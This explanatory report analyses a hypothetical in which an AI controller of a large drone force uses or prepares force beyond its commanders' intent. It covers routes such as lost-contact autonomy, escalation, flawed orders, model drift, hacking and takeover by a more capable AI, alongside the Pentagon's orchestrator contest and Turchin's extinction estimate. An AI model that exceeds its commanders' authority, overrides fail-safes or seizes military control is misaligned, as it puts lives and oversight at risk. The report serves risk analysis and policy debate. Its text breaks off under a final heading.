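# One AI in command of a robot army: how it could turn war-like, and the proposed safeguards

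## One AI commanding many weapons, and what a war-like state would be

A robot force is a large number of armed, uncrewed aircraft, boats or ground vehicles, or a mix of them, under common direction. Its controller is the AI system that assigns tasks to the machines. Human commanders give the controller a mission, such as guarding a stretch of coast, and the controller decides where each machine goes, what it watches and, if permitted, what it attacks. This report considers a scenario, which has not happened, in which the controller begins to use force, or to prepare for it, in ways its commanders did not intend.

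Militaries hand this task to software because of the number of machines involved. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, concluded that humans cannot directly steer the individual machines of a large group, and that trying to do so would be counterproductive. When the US Air Force began testing Perdix, a group of 103 very small drones that an aircraft releases in flight, the planning process called for a flight plan for every drone. The drones work out their own paths in the air, so the planners had to plan instead for a box of airspace in which the group could fly any path. Commanders of a robot force would likewise set the mission and the limits, and software would work out the rest.

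### Autonomous weapons and human control

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense has used nearly those words since 2012 and kept them when it revised its policy in 2023, according to Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023). The US definition also includes weapons that an operator supervises, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). In September 2026 a United Nations expert group agreed on a similar description, and its chair explained that it applies based on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, a drone that can attack on its own fits the description even while its operators make it wait for permission.

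Choosing the target is what distinguishes autonomous weapons from decision-support tools, which only inform a human's choice, as the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* explains. The draft before the United Nations group in August 2026 referred to a combination of weapons and technological components, so the software that picks the target need not be in the machine that hits it. A controller in a command post and a thousand simple drones that fly where it sends them could together form one autonomous weapon.

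A weapon with a human in the loop stops and waits for approval before each attack. With a human on the loop, it continues unless the person watching intervenes. With a human out of the loop, nobody can watch and intervene in time. Scharre (2016) wrote in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that a person in or on the loop will not necessarily prevent the first mistake, because the fault may become apparent only after something has gone wrong. The person can still limit the harm that follows.

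Scharre measures this by damage potential, the harm a failing system can do before someone corrects it. He compared weapons that could all use the same radar-seeking sensor. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar its operator has chosen. The Israeli Harpy circles for more than two and a half hours and dives on a radar it finds for itself. If the sensor mistakes a friendly radar for an enemy one, the Harpy has far more time and space to find a wrong target, but it can still hit only one. A reusable drone with several missiles and no human in the loop could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition. Speed also matters, because an operator on the loop who needs a minute to recognise a fault cannot intervene in time if the force can finish its attacks within that minute.

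### One controller or a swarm

A swarm is many machines that coordinate by exchanging information, with or without a central controller. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe four ways to organise one:

- Centralised control: a controller receives the humans' order and tasks each machine individually. The machines do not work together directly, much as airliners near an airport coordinate through the control tower.
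- Hierarchical control: orders go to several "squad leaders", which pass them down.
- Ensemble-level control: the operator broadcasts one order to the whole group, and each machine decides how to carry out its part.
- Behavioural control: every machine carries a library of programmed behaviours, and the operator chooses which one the group runs.

Some specialists reserve the word "swarm" for groups with no central controller. Bates and Quick (2025), in *Drones Aren’t Swarming Yet*, imagine a battle between two forces of 500 drones. On the Blue side, one operator runs all 500 in scripted formations. The Red drones share a picture of the battle over short-range links, divide the targets among themselves, one per drone, and keep doing so when jamming cuts them off from headquarters. Bates and Quick reported that they had seen no evidence of a Red-style swarm anywhere, and that American industry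 was building towards the Blue design. Bates runs a company that licenses software for the Red design, so she has a commercial interest in judging current systems inadequate. If they are right about where the industry is heading, a large robot force in the near future is more likely than not to have a central controller. The Pentagon's current software for commanding mixed drone fleets is an attempt to do part of that controller's job.

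An enemy that attacks a swarm's central controller could cripple or hijack the whole swarm. Scharre (2015), in *Commanding the Swarm*, argued that an enemy can do this to only parts of a fully decentralised swarm, but that the swarm's own commanders may find its specific actions harder to predict. Klare, in *Will AI Weapons of War Start Communicating with Each Other?*, takes up this unpredictability and worries that such a swarm could settle on escalatory tactics that nobody programmed. He also suggests that a swarm might override its own fail-safes, but this is speculation, and he puts it mostly as questions.

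Backup controllers do not remove the weakness either. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe a scheme in which the robot with the lowest tail number takes over if the enemy destroys the controller. This gives no protection against a controller that still works but sends the wrong orders, because nothing triggers the handover.

### What counts as a war-like state

This report uses "war-like state" as a working term for a lasting change in which a controller uses force, or prepares to use it, beyond what its commanders intended. It is not an established technical term.

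The nearest official term is "unintended engagement", which in the US policy means force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. One missile that hits the wrong truck is an unintended engagement. In a war-like state, the controller keeps assigning such attacks or preparing the force for them. Preparation counts because it can be dangerous even if no shot is fired. For example, a controller that masses armed boats off a neighbour's harbour in peacetime has gone beyond its commanders' intent, and the neighbour may respond. The definition of a war-like state excludes any war that commanders order, however aggressive. It also covers only conduct, so the machine need not feel hostility or understand what war is.

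The weak point in the definition is the word "intended", since commanders may disagree among themselves. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and stresses that it is always relative to a particular person or group and a particular level. A regional commander might get exactly the aggressive patrols he wanted while his government loses its policy of restraint. "Intended" is therefore most sensibly read as intended by whoever has the authority to decide on force. Chin and colleagues also argue that people can lose control through AI far less capable than superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability). A robot force could therefore go wrong in this way with fairly ordinary software in charge.

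### Five routes into it

The least dramatic way for such an AI to turn war-like is a change of operating mode. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) points out that some loitering munitions, which circle an area in search of a target, may shift between attacks that a human authorises and attacks that the AI carries out alone. Suppose the designers let a controller act alone whenever it loses contact with headquarters. Jamming or a broken relay would then free thousands of machines to attack without human permission, even though nothing in the controller had malfunctioned. Militaries have a reason to want such a rule, because a force that cannot defend itself under jamming is easy to destroy. Scharre warned in 2016 that sending a fully autonomous armed drone on patrol before a war could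 amount to delegating the decision to start one.

Escalation takes two systems, with each side's controller responding to the other's moves as its designers planned until the exchange reaches a level that neither side's commanders chose. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Klare quotes, warned in 2021 of "challenging and untested complexities of interaction" between such weapons. This can happen even if neither controller is faulty, and an army that tests only its own controller will not find the problem.

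A badly specified goal leaves out something that a human officer would have supplied. Klare gives a sample order for a swarm: destroy all enemy radars and anti-aircraft batteries within certain coordinates. Taken literally, this order has no provision for a ceasefire. Part of the difficulty is the language used to give orders. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli quote the analyst Ilachinski, who wants such a language to be mathematically precise enough to produce unambiguous behaviour and simple enough for an operator who does not program, two requirements that are hard to meet together.

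Sometimes the model changes while its orders stay the same. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that AI models that advise commanders may drift over time in ways that operators cannot detect. A more severe form of change is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow task becomes harmful in a broad range of situations. The evidence for this comes from language models, so applying it to a weapons controller is an inference.

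The remaining route is an error in the controller's information about the situation. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give the example of an AI border patrol that misinterprets warning shots as an attack and returns fire, or recommends doing so. They also mention a targeting model trained in forests that misidentifies vehicles in a desert. High confidence does not rule out such errors. Scharre describes image-recognition networks that identified abstract wavy lines as animals or objects with more than 99.6% confidence. Human approval may not help much either if the approving officer sees only what the controller displays. In the border example, the error can also provoke a real attack when the other side shoots back.

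These routes can overlap, as that example shows, but they need different remedies. Better sensors would help against a false belief but do nothing about an order with no stopping point. Checking for broken parts doesn't cover every route either. The US policy's list of causes of failure includes human error, malfunction, lost communications and software faults, but an escalating exchange can happen without any of these.

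Seizure by an intruder is a separate danger, because the controller then obeys someone else and the aggression follows a human plan. Civilians and neighbouring states might not be able to tell the difference, but the two dangers need largely different defences. Stronger checks on who may issue orders would keep an intruder out but would not block any of the five routes. A central controller is also a more valuable target, since whoever seizes it controls the whole force. Defense One (2015) noted that a software "kill switch" works only while the communication links hold and the weapon still responds to commands. A capable intruder would presumably attack both the links and the weapon's ability to respond.

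### Why one controller changes the scale of a failure

To see how common direction affects risk, suppose each of 10,000 machines has a 0.1% chance of developing a dangerous fault during an operation. The 0.1% figure is only illustrative.

If 10,000 machines each have an independent 0.1% chance of a fault, the expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10. The actual number will nearly always be close to that, and the chance of 30 or more is about one in four million. If one controller commands all the machines and the 0.1% chance of a fault lies in the controller instead, the expected number is still 10, but there is a 0.1% chance that all the machines fail and a 99.9% chance that none do. Splitting the force among ten controllers, each with 1,000 machines, puts the risk between these two cases, provided that the controllers fail independently.

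| Arrangement | Expected failures | Chance that none fail | Chance that all 10,000 fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 independent machines | 10 | 0.005% | 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰⁰ |
| Ten independent controllers | 10 | 99.0% | 1 in 10³⁰ |
| One controller | 10 | 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |

Here, only a shared failure, in which one fault affects many machines at once, could realistically cause a catastrophe. Commanders can probably disable or shoot down ten rogue drones, but ten thousand acting together could start a war. The "none fail" column matters too, because independent faults break a few machines in almost every operation, which gives engineers steady warning and a chance to learn. A shared fault gives no warning in 999 operations out of 1,000, so a long clean record is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Over 1,000 such operations, the chance of at least one total failure is about 63%.

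Real forces would fall somewhere between the extremes. Machines without a common controller still share faults if they run the same software. Scharre pointed out that a flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to be present in every identical copy, whereas soldiers make mistakes all the time but are extremely unlikely to make precisely the same one by the thousand. A human army can also act on one bad order, but that order has to pass through many people, any of whom may query or refuse it.

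### Studying something that has not happened

Researchers cannot estimate the probability of this scenario from past events, because there are none to count. Theory does not supply it either. Scharre draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of "normal accidents", which holds that failures in complex and tightly linked systems are inevitable over a long enough time, but that their rate is often impossible to predict. Researchers can instead examine events and models that each contain part of the scenario. These include military incidents, such as a missile battery that shot down friendly aircraft, as well as events in finance, tests of language models, and Alexey Turchin's theoretical model of a standing robot army. For each, the useful questions are what set off the change in behaviour, why it spread or stayed contained, and what would have stopped it. An answer from a stock market,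 for example, applies to a battlefield only where the same mechanism is at work in both.

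## The Pentagon's software for commanding mixed drone fleets

The Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator is software that would let one person direct a mixed group of uncrewed aircraft, boats and ground vehicles by speaking or typing orders. The US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War, opened a contest to build it on 13 January 2026, with up to $100 million in prizes. According to the Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026), the software should turn a commander's intent into instructions machines can carry out. The unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, runs the contest with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, part of Special Operations Command.

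Companies work through a series of short development rounds, and any company that fails a round drops out. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reported that the rounds would take about six months, but they have taken longer. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reported that the department announced progress on 19 November 2026 but promised results only once the contest ends. The Orchestrator is still a group of competing prototypes, and the department has not published how well any of them works.

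### From a spoken order to a single machine

The Pentagon's guidance to companies, which Breaking Defense quotes, includes a sample order that the software must be able to handle. In it, the operator tells the vehicles to hold position, save their batteries and wait for further orders "unless a threat crosses Line Bravo".

The operator first decides what the fleet should achieve and sets the limits, timing and priorities in plain language. That makes the system simple to use, but plain language is imprecise, so the software has to make the instructions precise. For this order, it must work out what counts as a threat and what the vehicles should do when one crosses the line, since the order does not specify the response.

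Next, the software automatically converts the words into a structured command. This is the step where language models have a documented role. The department has not disclosed whether the operator must check the converted command before the fleet acts on it.

The software then makes a plan and assigns each vehicle a task. For example, it might send drones to fly cover for robot boats. Breaking Defense reported that the software should also adapt the plan to new information without asking the human. How far it may change the plan before it has to ask is undisclosed. Under the sample order, it might move two armed boats closer to the line to get a better view. The software would treat this as a small adjustment, but a neighbouring navy could take it for preparation to attack.

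Fury, a commercial product from Scout AI, illustrates how this stage can work. According to Uncrewed Systems' *Swarm control*, Fury gives each vehicle its task in natural language, follows progress through video and other data, and redirects the rest of the fleet when one aircraft finds the target. In company footage that NextGenDefense described, the system confirmed the human's orders and sent ground vehicles into hidden positions. Drones took off from the vehicles to search, and when they found the target, one attacked while another kept watch. Uncrewed Systems describes the operator as "in the loop for supervision", although an operator who only supervises would be "on the loop".

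Each vehicle receives its own task and steers itself. According to NextGenDefense, the Orchestrator must work with existing military vehicles and require little modification to them. AI Spectrum India, a secondhand source, says the software should choose each vehicle's actions from a "playbook" for that type of vehicle and keep logs for later review. If that is right, playbooks could be a useful safeguard, because a misunderstood order could not make a boat attack if its playbook contained no attacks.

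The department has published least about the attack itself. Manson's *SpaceX to compete in Pentagon contest for autonomous drone tech* quotes the department's description of the later phases, which lists "target-related awareness and sharing" and finally "launch to termination". The last phrase probably covers a one-way attack drone's whole flight, up to impact. The department has not disclosed whether a human must approve each attack.

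In a related experiment, it is unclear how far a human chose the targets. On 8 January 2026 the Pentagon flew four drones, a leader and three that destroy themselves on impact, against three simulated tanks. The drones hit all three tanks within seconds. The narrator of the official video said that "the leader drone will identify what needs to be hit". Auterion, the company whose software coordinated the drones, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Only the narrator's version, taken literally, describes an autonomous weapon. Both accounts could be true if a person marked the tanks and the leader drone then recognised them.

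The operator may also lose contact with the fleet after giving the order. The guidance requires the software to work when connections come and go, and the Orchestrator may eventually have to run with no outside connection. The software must therefore show the operator accurately which vehicles are in contact, "preventing false assumptions of control". Suppose a screen shows 30 boats, ten of which lost contact several minutes ago. An accurate display would keep the operator from relying on a recall order to those ten, but it would not bring them back. The department has not disclosed what vehicles may do while they are out of contact. If they are allowed to attack, jamming could trigger the change of operating mode that is one of the routes into a war-like state.

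### Language models and their suppliers

Two of the bids that the Pentagon chose include OpenAI's technology, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Made Pitch In Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud*, which carries a Bloomberg report. One of them, led by Applied Intuition, a defence contractor that makes autonomous vehicles, limits OpenAI's technology to converting commanders' instructions into digital ones. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that the technology would not operate the swarm, connect to weapons or have authority over targets. By contrast, Manson reported that SpaceX and its subsidiary xAI expected to work on the entire project.

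Anthropic proposed using its Claude model to translate orders and coordinate the fleet, with no AI targeting and a human able to stop the system. The Pentagon did not select the bid. It selected Google, which withdrew on 11 February, according to UAS Vision's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest*. Google officially cited a lack of resources, but internal records show that it withdrew after an ethics review. Much of this information comes from anonymous sources who spoke to Bloomberg in the contest's first months, and some of the companies may have dropped out since.

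Several of Manson's sources thought it important to limit generative AI to translating orders and keep it from controlling the drones' behaviour. Translation is easier to check than behaviour in flight, because software can show the operator its version of the order before anything moves. But a translation error can still affect the whole fleet, because every vehicle acts on the translated order. For example, the model might turn "unless a threat crosses" into "until a threat crosses". The limit is therefore a strong safeguard only if somebody reads the translation, which an operator in a hurry may not do.

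Strachan, in *Team Players*, expects the Orchestrator to resemble a large language model and sees several weaknesses in such models. They tend to fill gaps in an instruction with assumptions, and small changes in phrasing can alter what they do. An enemy could try to insert hostile instructions into the text the model reads or corrupt its training data. Strachan also argues that these models do not inherently understand the rules for using force or when an action escalates a conflict. He concludes that commanders must explicitly state what authority they delegate and be able to revoke it, and that the software should never infer that authority.

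### How many drones, and who would run them

The Drone Dominance Program buys cheap one-way attack drones through contests in which military operators fly the companies' products. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the department planned to buy about 60,000 drones after the second contest. The first had led to orders for about 30,000. The products also improved. Only 24% of drones in the first contest flew 10 kilometres, while all 11 models that flew the long-distance test in the second reached 15.

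The programme aims for more than 200,000 drones. Owen West, then director of the Defense Innovation Unit, told the Senate that the target date was January 2028 and that the drones would cost $1.1 billion over 18 months, which works out at no more than about $5,500 each.

These drones may not form a single robot force. At a hearing of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026), a speaker said that Drone Dominance concentrates on small first-person-view drones, which a pilot steers by watching video from the drone's camera. The Defense Autonomous Warfare Group leads on larger attack drones. Many of the 60,000 could therefore have one pilot each. But the department does connect the two efforts, and Newsroom America reported that the Orchestrator is supposed to help combat units use cheap drones in large numbers. The department has not published how many vehicles one operator should command through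 the Orchestrator. That number matters more for this scenario than the purchase total, because it determines how many machines a single misunderstood order could affect.

The department is also creating an organisation for this kind of warfare. On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, with a four-star officer at its head, to speed up the adoption of robotic systems across the armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that a temporary team, Project Agincourt, would prepare it. A memo that the team issued on 30 November sets out the timetable, as Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported on 2 December:

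- 4 December 2026: guidance to the armed forces, including instructions on new careers in robotics.
- 31 December 2026: consultation with Congress about the command's powers.
- 7 January 2027: nomination of the first commander.
- 1 October 2027: initial operational capability, the point at which the command can begin its work.

A new command of this kind needs a law from Congress. The memo's signatories wrote that if Congress doesn't pass one, the defence secretary can delegate powers he already has.

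The command's approved mission is mostly to build and sustain uncrewed forces. It does not place every drone under one operational commander, let alone one AI. The command could still make the software more uniform. In July 2026 the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* had already made one office the "single joint integrator" for all uncrewed and autonomous programmes. That office has good reason to prefer common software, because drones from different makers are much easier to use together when they take orders in the same way, but they could then also share the same faults.

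### Machines per operator

Ukraine sent more than a million drones to its frontline units in 2025, but those units use one operator for each drone, according to Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* (2026). When journalists write about drone swarms in that war, they may only mean that many drones are in the air at once. Drones with separate pilots are still dangerous, but they have no common controller that could turn all of them war-like.

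The higher ratios come from demonstrations. In the January experiment with simulated tanks, one operator directed four drones. Defense One also describes two older US Navy programmes, one with about a dozen autonomous boats in very simple manoeuvres and another whose drones followed choreographed movements. NextGenDefense reported that Singapore's armed forces flew more than 100 autonomous drones in an exercise, but the number of aircraft does not show how many people were directing them. In the January test, no enemy was trying to jam or shoot down a sizeable force, and the targets did not shoot back. A ratio from a demonstration is therefore closer to an upper limit than to what an operator could manage in battle.

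### The argument over delegating control

The first military argument for software like the Orchestrator is that commanders cannot spare a trained operator for every drone, so without it many of the new drones would have nobody to fly them. The July memo adds that adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year. A country that needed one pilot per drone would have to find pilots as fast as it built drones.

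Speed is another reason. Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who leads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, wants to act at a "speed and tempo" that overwhelms an opponent. Strachan argues that as the number of machines grows, a force becomes limited by how much data its people can take in rather than how much they have.

The need to keep fighting under jamming is probably the hardest argument for critics to answer. But it also supports their main point, because the military most needs the software to act alone when jamming prevents anyone from correcting it.

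Critics mainly question whether one person can oversee so many machines. Donovan also wants human oversight, and said at the launch that the human must always have "a clear understanding of what the system is doing and why". Whether this is possible at the speed he wants depends on what the human has to approve. Suppose an operator needs 20 seconds to check a target. Approving 50 attacks one at a time would take almost 17 minutes, far too long if the drones can strike within seconds. Approving all 50 as a group would be faster, but nobody would have properly checked each target. Adding operators would restore the checks, but would undo much of the reduction in staff that justified the software.

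The disagreement is therefore largely about which decisions to hand over. Humans give up little control when software works out which of five boats is nearest to a suspicious vessel, but a great deal when it decides that the vessel is hostile. Strachan draws the line between these two decisions in an imagined undersea patrol. An officer identifies an enemy vehicle with an AI's help and authorises the strike with a personal code. The software then passes the order to the three vehicles on patrol, and one of them attacks. This works well when there is one intruder and the officer has time to think. An attack by 200 drones would put much more pressure on the officer to let the software decide.

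### One operator compared with one AI in command

The Orchestrator's public requirements fall well short of putting an AI in command. A person starts each mission, sets its limits and can stop the vehicles as long as the communication links work. If several operators each have their own fleet, a bad order from one operator reaches only that operator's fleet.

The operators would still share the software. If 100 operators each command 50 vehicles, one operator's careless order may make 50 machines do something wrong, but an update that causes the Orchestrator to misread a common phrase may affect all 5,000 as soon as their operators use that phrase. The operators would not be independent checks on such a fault, because they would all see the situation through the same faulty software. Buying from several companies would reduce this danger, provided that their products do not rely on the same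 language model. The Defense Innovation Unit expects to make more than one award, but the forces may still end up using only one product.

The difference also shrinks as orders become longer and more conditional. The order about Line Bravo already tells the fleet what to wait for after the operator has stopped speaking. If the vehicles are armed, have permission to attack whatever crosses the line and then lose contact, the software commands them until the link returns. This step requires only a change in the software's permissions, not a new technical ability. The most important facts the department has not disclosed about the Orchestrator are therefore how long an order stays valid without contact and what the vehicles may attack in that time.

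## Alexey Turchin's model of a standing robot army

In *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity* (2018), Alexey Turchin, a researcher at the Science for Life Extension Foundation, considered whether autonomous weapons could kill nearly everyone on Earth. The title refers to *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 film in which terrorists attack a university with small autonomous drones. Turchin concluded that drones alone were unlikely to cause human extinction. But he argued that once a state has a large robot army, a simple wrong instruction would be enough to turn it on people, even without superintelligence.

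### Why the instruction can be simple

Turchin illustrates the claim with a program that has three steps: find a human, kill the human, repeat. The program can be this short because the army's machines can already do the difficult parts, which are navigating, recognising people, coordinating and attacking. Their engineers gave them those abilities for ordinary military reasons.

The claim therefore depends on how the army is built. The machines must be able to identify people in general, not only radars or tanks. A single instruction must reach all of them, as it would in a force with one controller, and nothing lower in the chain of command, such as a vehicle's playbook of permitted actions, can be able to block it.

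Turchin mentions some simple restrictions that would make autonomous drones much safer, such as switching off after ten hours or never leaving a defined area. These are about as easy to write as the harmful program. How well they work would depend on where the engineers put them. A time limit fixed in each drone would still apply if the controller sent a bad order, but a faulty controller could leave out a limit that it had to send with each order.

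Turchin's program is short, but it is hard to imagine a programmer writing its three steps by mistake. It is easier to imagine a software fault removing the limits from an order. Suppose an order tells the force to attack anyone carrying a weapon inside a marked area until midnight. If a fault deleted the area and the deadline, the order would be to attack anyone carrying a weapon, anywhere, indefinitely. This would not kill everyone, but the targets would include a neighbouring country's border guards and the army's own soldiers.

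### Four ways for an army to receive a wrong order

A robot army could launch by accident, a risk Turchin compares to the near misses with nuclear weapons. He expects an arms race to make the consequences worse. During the Cold War, each side assumed that it would lose most of its missiles to a first strike or to defences, so it built far more than it would have needed without those losses. Turchin estimates that the Soviet Union built about 100 times more. If states reasoned the same way about drones, an accident could involve a much larger army than anyone had planned to use.

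In a command error, the force launches when it should, but with the wrong order. In *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger list "wrong command to robotic army" as a human error. They place it well before human-level AI, when robots have limited intelligence, similar to a self-driving car's. A badly specified goal would also be a command error.

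Turchin also considers intruders hacking the army and taking control of it. The last route he describes is a takeover by a more capable AI. Other writers, including Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, had assumed that a superintelligence would use advanced technology to build its own weapons. Turchin replies that an AI only somewhat more capable than humans might not have time for this and would use the robots that armies had already built. He and Denkenberger also think such an AI would have reasons to seek military power whatever its final goal.

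The first two routes can begin with an error by the army's own people or software. In the other two, an outsider takes command. A limit built into each machine could help against all four, because it applies no matter who sent the order, as long as an intruder cannot rewrite it.

### The cost argument

Turchin begins with a model he calls oversimplified. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion and assumes each drone kills one person. In 2018 a small drone with a camera cost about $30, so 10 billion of them would cost $300 billion. Turchin judges this too expensive for both terrorists and superpowers.

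Turchin took $100 billion as a safe upper limit on what a superpower might spend on one weapon, since the largest military projects, such as a new class of nuclear submarines, cost more than that over several years. With one drone for each of 10 billion people, this allows $10 per drone. He thought mass production could bring the price to $10 or lower. He used a cost calculator in which a thousandfold increase in production makes each unit seven times cheaper, and got an estimate of about $1.30. At that price, $100 billion would buy about 77 billion drones, or nearly eight per person.

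The spare drones matter because the assumption of one death per drone is so generous. If some drones fail, the total cost is the number of people multiplied by the price of a drone and divided by the share of drones that succeed. If one in four succeeds, $10 drones would cost $400 billion, four times Turchin's limit. The very low price of $1.30 is mainly an allowance for failure, since it would keep the programme within the limit as long as at least 13% of the drones succeeded.

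The assumption of perfect delivery is harder to defend. Turchin calculated that a billion 100-gram drones would weigh 100,000 tonnes, which only large cargo ships could carry. Ten billion would weigh a million tonnes, and someone would have to spread them across every inhabited region. He acknowledged that the carriers would cost even more than the drones, so his $300 billion estimate should at least double.

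The basic model also leaves out defence. Turchin considers it separately and argues that it would make little difference to the total, because only a few thousand people could have high-quality protection. For the millions of people in ships, bunkers and defended bases, he allows hundreds of drones per death, which adds about a billion drones. But he treats defence mainly as shelter. A worldwide attack would take time, during which governments could destroy the carriers and the drones still in storage.

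These objections are strong against a plan to kill everyone but weaker against an accident, because in an accident the state has built the army for other reasons. The price of drones then only affects how large that army is when something goes wrong.

### The conditions and the 1% estimate

Turchin collected the common objections to his scenario and turned each into a condition that would have to hold:

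- Price: a basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- Timing: superintelligence arrives at least several years after small, effective robot brains.
- Range: drones can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly with the help of carriers.
- Defence: drones can get past defences and outnumber the targets that those defences protect.
- Use: states build large drone armies during an intense conflict or arms race, and a cyberattack or command error could then turn the armies on civilians.

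Even then, extinction would require a particular chain of events, ending with an accidental command to attack all humans. Turchin puts the probability at 1%. He gives no calculation or time period for this figure, so it is best read as a personal judgement that the risk is small but worth attention.

Small changes in the assumptions would change the estimate a lot. If four independent conditions each have a 30% chance, the chance that all four hold is about 0.8%, but at 50% each it is about 6%. The real conditions are not independent, since an arms race could make drones cheaper, increase their range and fill the stockpiles at the same time.

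Turchin thought drones were much more likely to contribute to a catastrophe with several causes, such as a world war that also involved nuclear and biological weapons, than to cause one alone. Turchin and Denkenberger likewise expected killer drones to add to global instability rather than cause a catastrophe on their own. This scenario requires far fewer drones and is closer to what a war-like controller might plausibly bring about.

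### The dispute over *Slaughterbots*

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from advanced technology, released the film *Slaughterbots* in November 2017 with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. They wanted a treaty banning autonomous weapons. Paul Scharre, who had led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 US policy on such weapons, replied a month later in IEEE Spectrum with *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017). He thought the film worked well as propaganda but failed as an argument for a ban.

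In a reply quoted in Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018), Scharre identified four assumptions in the film: governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, there would be no effective defence against them, governments would be unable to keep them from terrorists, and terrorists would be able to launch large coordinated attacks. He considered these assumptions questionable at best and in some cases "completely fanciful". He was most confident about defence, because the US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and trap small drones.

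Russell and three colleagues responded in January 2018. According to Turchin's summary, they argued that states might have reasons to build large drone armies, that defence was not easy, and that terrorists could obtain many drones. Scharre replied in *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (IEEE Spectrum, 2018) that the two sides agreed on what was technically feasible but disagreed about how governments and other institutions would react, which engineering alone cannot settle. He predicted that non-state groups would launch larger drone attacks, with more autonomy and eventually swarming, but doubted that they could reach the scale of weapons of mass destruction.

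Much of this dispute is about terrorists, so it only partly applies to a standing army. In Turchin's scenarios of accidental launch or command error, the state that built the drones still has them, so keeping them away from terrorists would not help. An error could cause mass killing even if the state built the drones for the battlefield. Scharre's point about defence still applies, but a country's air defences may treat its own drones as friendly and could take some time to start shooting at them.

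Others object that few people would want to do what the film shows. A commenter on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* argued in 2026 that anyone who wanted to kill civilians indiscriminately would have cheaper ways to do it than drones. This is a good reason to doubt some of the terrorist scenarios, but it does not apply to accidents, which require no motive.

Early campaigners for a ban warned mainly about weapons that would hit civilians by mistake, for example by taking a child with a toy gun for a fighter. Russell (2022) later called this focus "a strategic mistake". His film was instead about how many people someone could deliberately kill with such weapons. A misdirected robot army would combine the two concerns, since one mistake could cause many attacks.

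### Barriers to a global catastrophe

Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023) give the most careful assessment of the numbers in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*. They define a global catastrophe as an event, or a series of connected events, that kills at least a million people across several regions within a few years. Although this threshold is far lower than extinction, they concluded that autonomous weapons were unlikely to reach it in the near term. They considered combinations of AI and nuclear weapons considerably more dangerous.

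Maas and colleagues found larger barriers than money. They cite an estimate by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, one of Russell's co-authors on the reply to Scharre, that a drone attack causing 100,000 casualties would cost $40 million. He assumed that each drone costs $100, that half of them succeed, and that delivery doubles the total cost. Maas and colleagues thought drones might still be less cost-effective than most existing weapons of mass destruction, but not dramatically so.

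Supply looked like a more serious obstacle. Aguirre's figures imply that causing a million casualties would take two million drones. In 2019 the defence analysts Janes expected militaries worldwide to buy about 2,000 attack drones and 80,000 surveillance drones over the following decade. Maas and colleagues also wrote that very small drones have too little power and range to do much more than reconnaissance, and that they had hardly considered delivery in their cost comparison.

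They also gave reasons why these barriers might fall. A state preparing for war with an equal could greatly increase production, which would also reduce the price of each drone. The US Navy was already discussing in 2020 how to deal with "super swarms" of up to a million drones. But they thought that states with nuclear weapons would probably keep them and add swarms. They quoted the analyst Zachary Kallenborn, who expected that a swarm could do as much damage as the bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but less than most larger nuclear weapons.

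Dubber and Lazar (2025) offer another argument for calm in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They point out that even a weapon beyond human control cannot keep operating without fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so a single rogue platform is "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe. They worry more about AI agents that carry out cyberattacks, because software can copy itself and needs no fuel.

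This argument is convincing for one machine, and it also limits how long a whole force could keep fighting, but it does much less to limit the first attack. A one-way attack drone needs only enough energy for a single flight, so a controller with 10,000 of them could launch 10,000 attacks before resupply mattered. People would have to stop the force before launch or within minutes of it. Refusing to refuel the reusable drones and boats that survive would help, unless the controller also runs the depots.

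Both arguments put the maximum damage well below extinction. But a robot force could start a war by killing far fewer than a million people. If 1,000 drones attacked a neighbouring country's bases and only 250 got through, the neighbour would still have good reason to treat the attack as an invasion.

### Which conditions have changed by 2026

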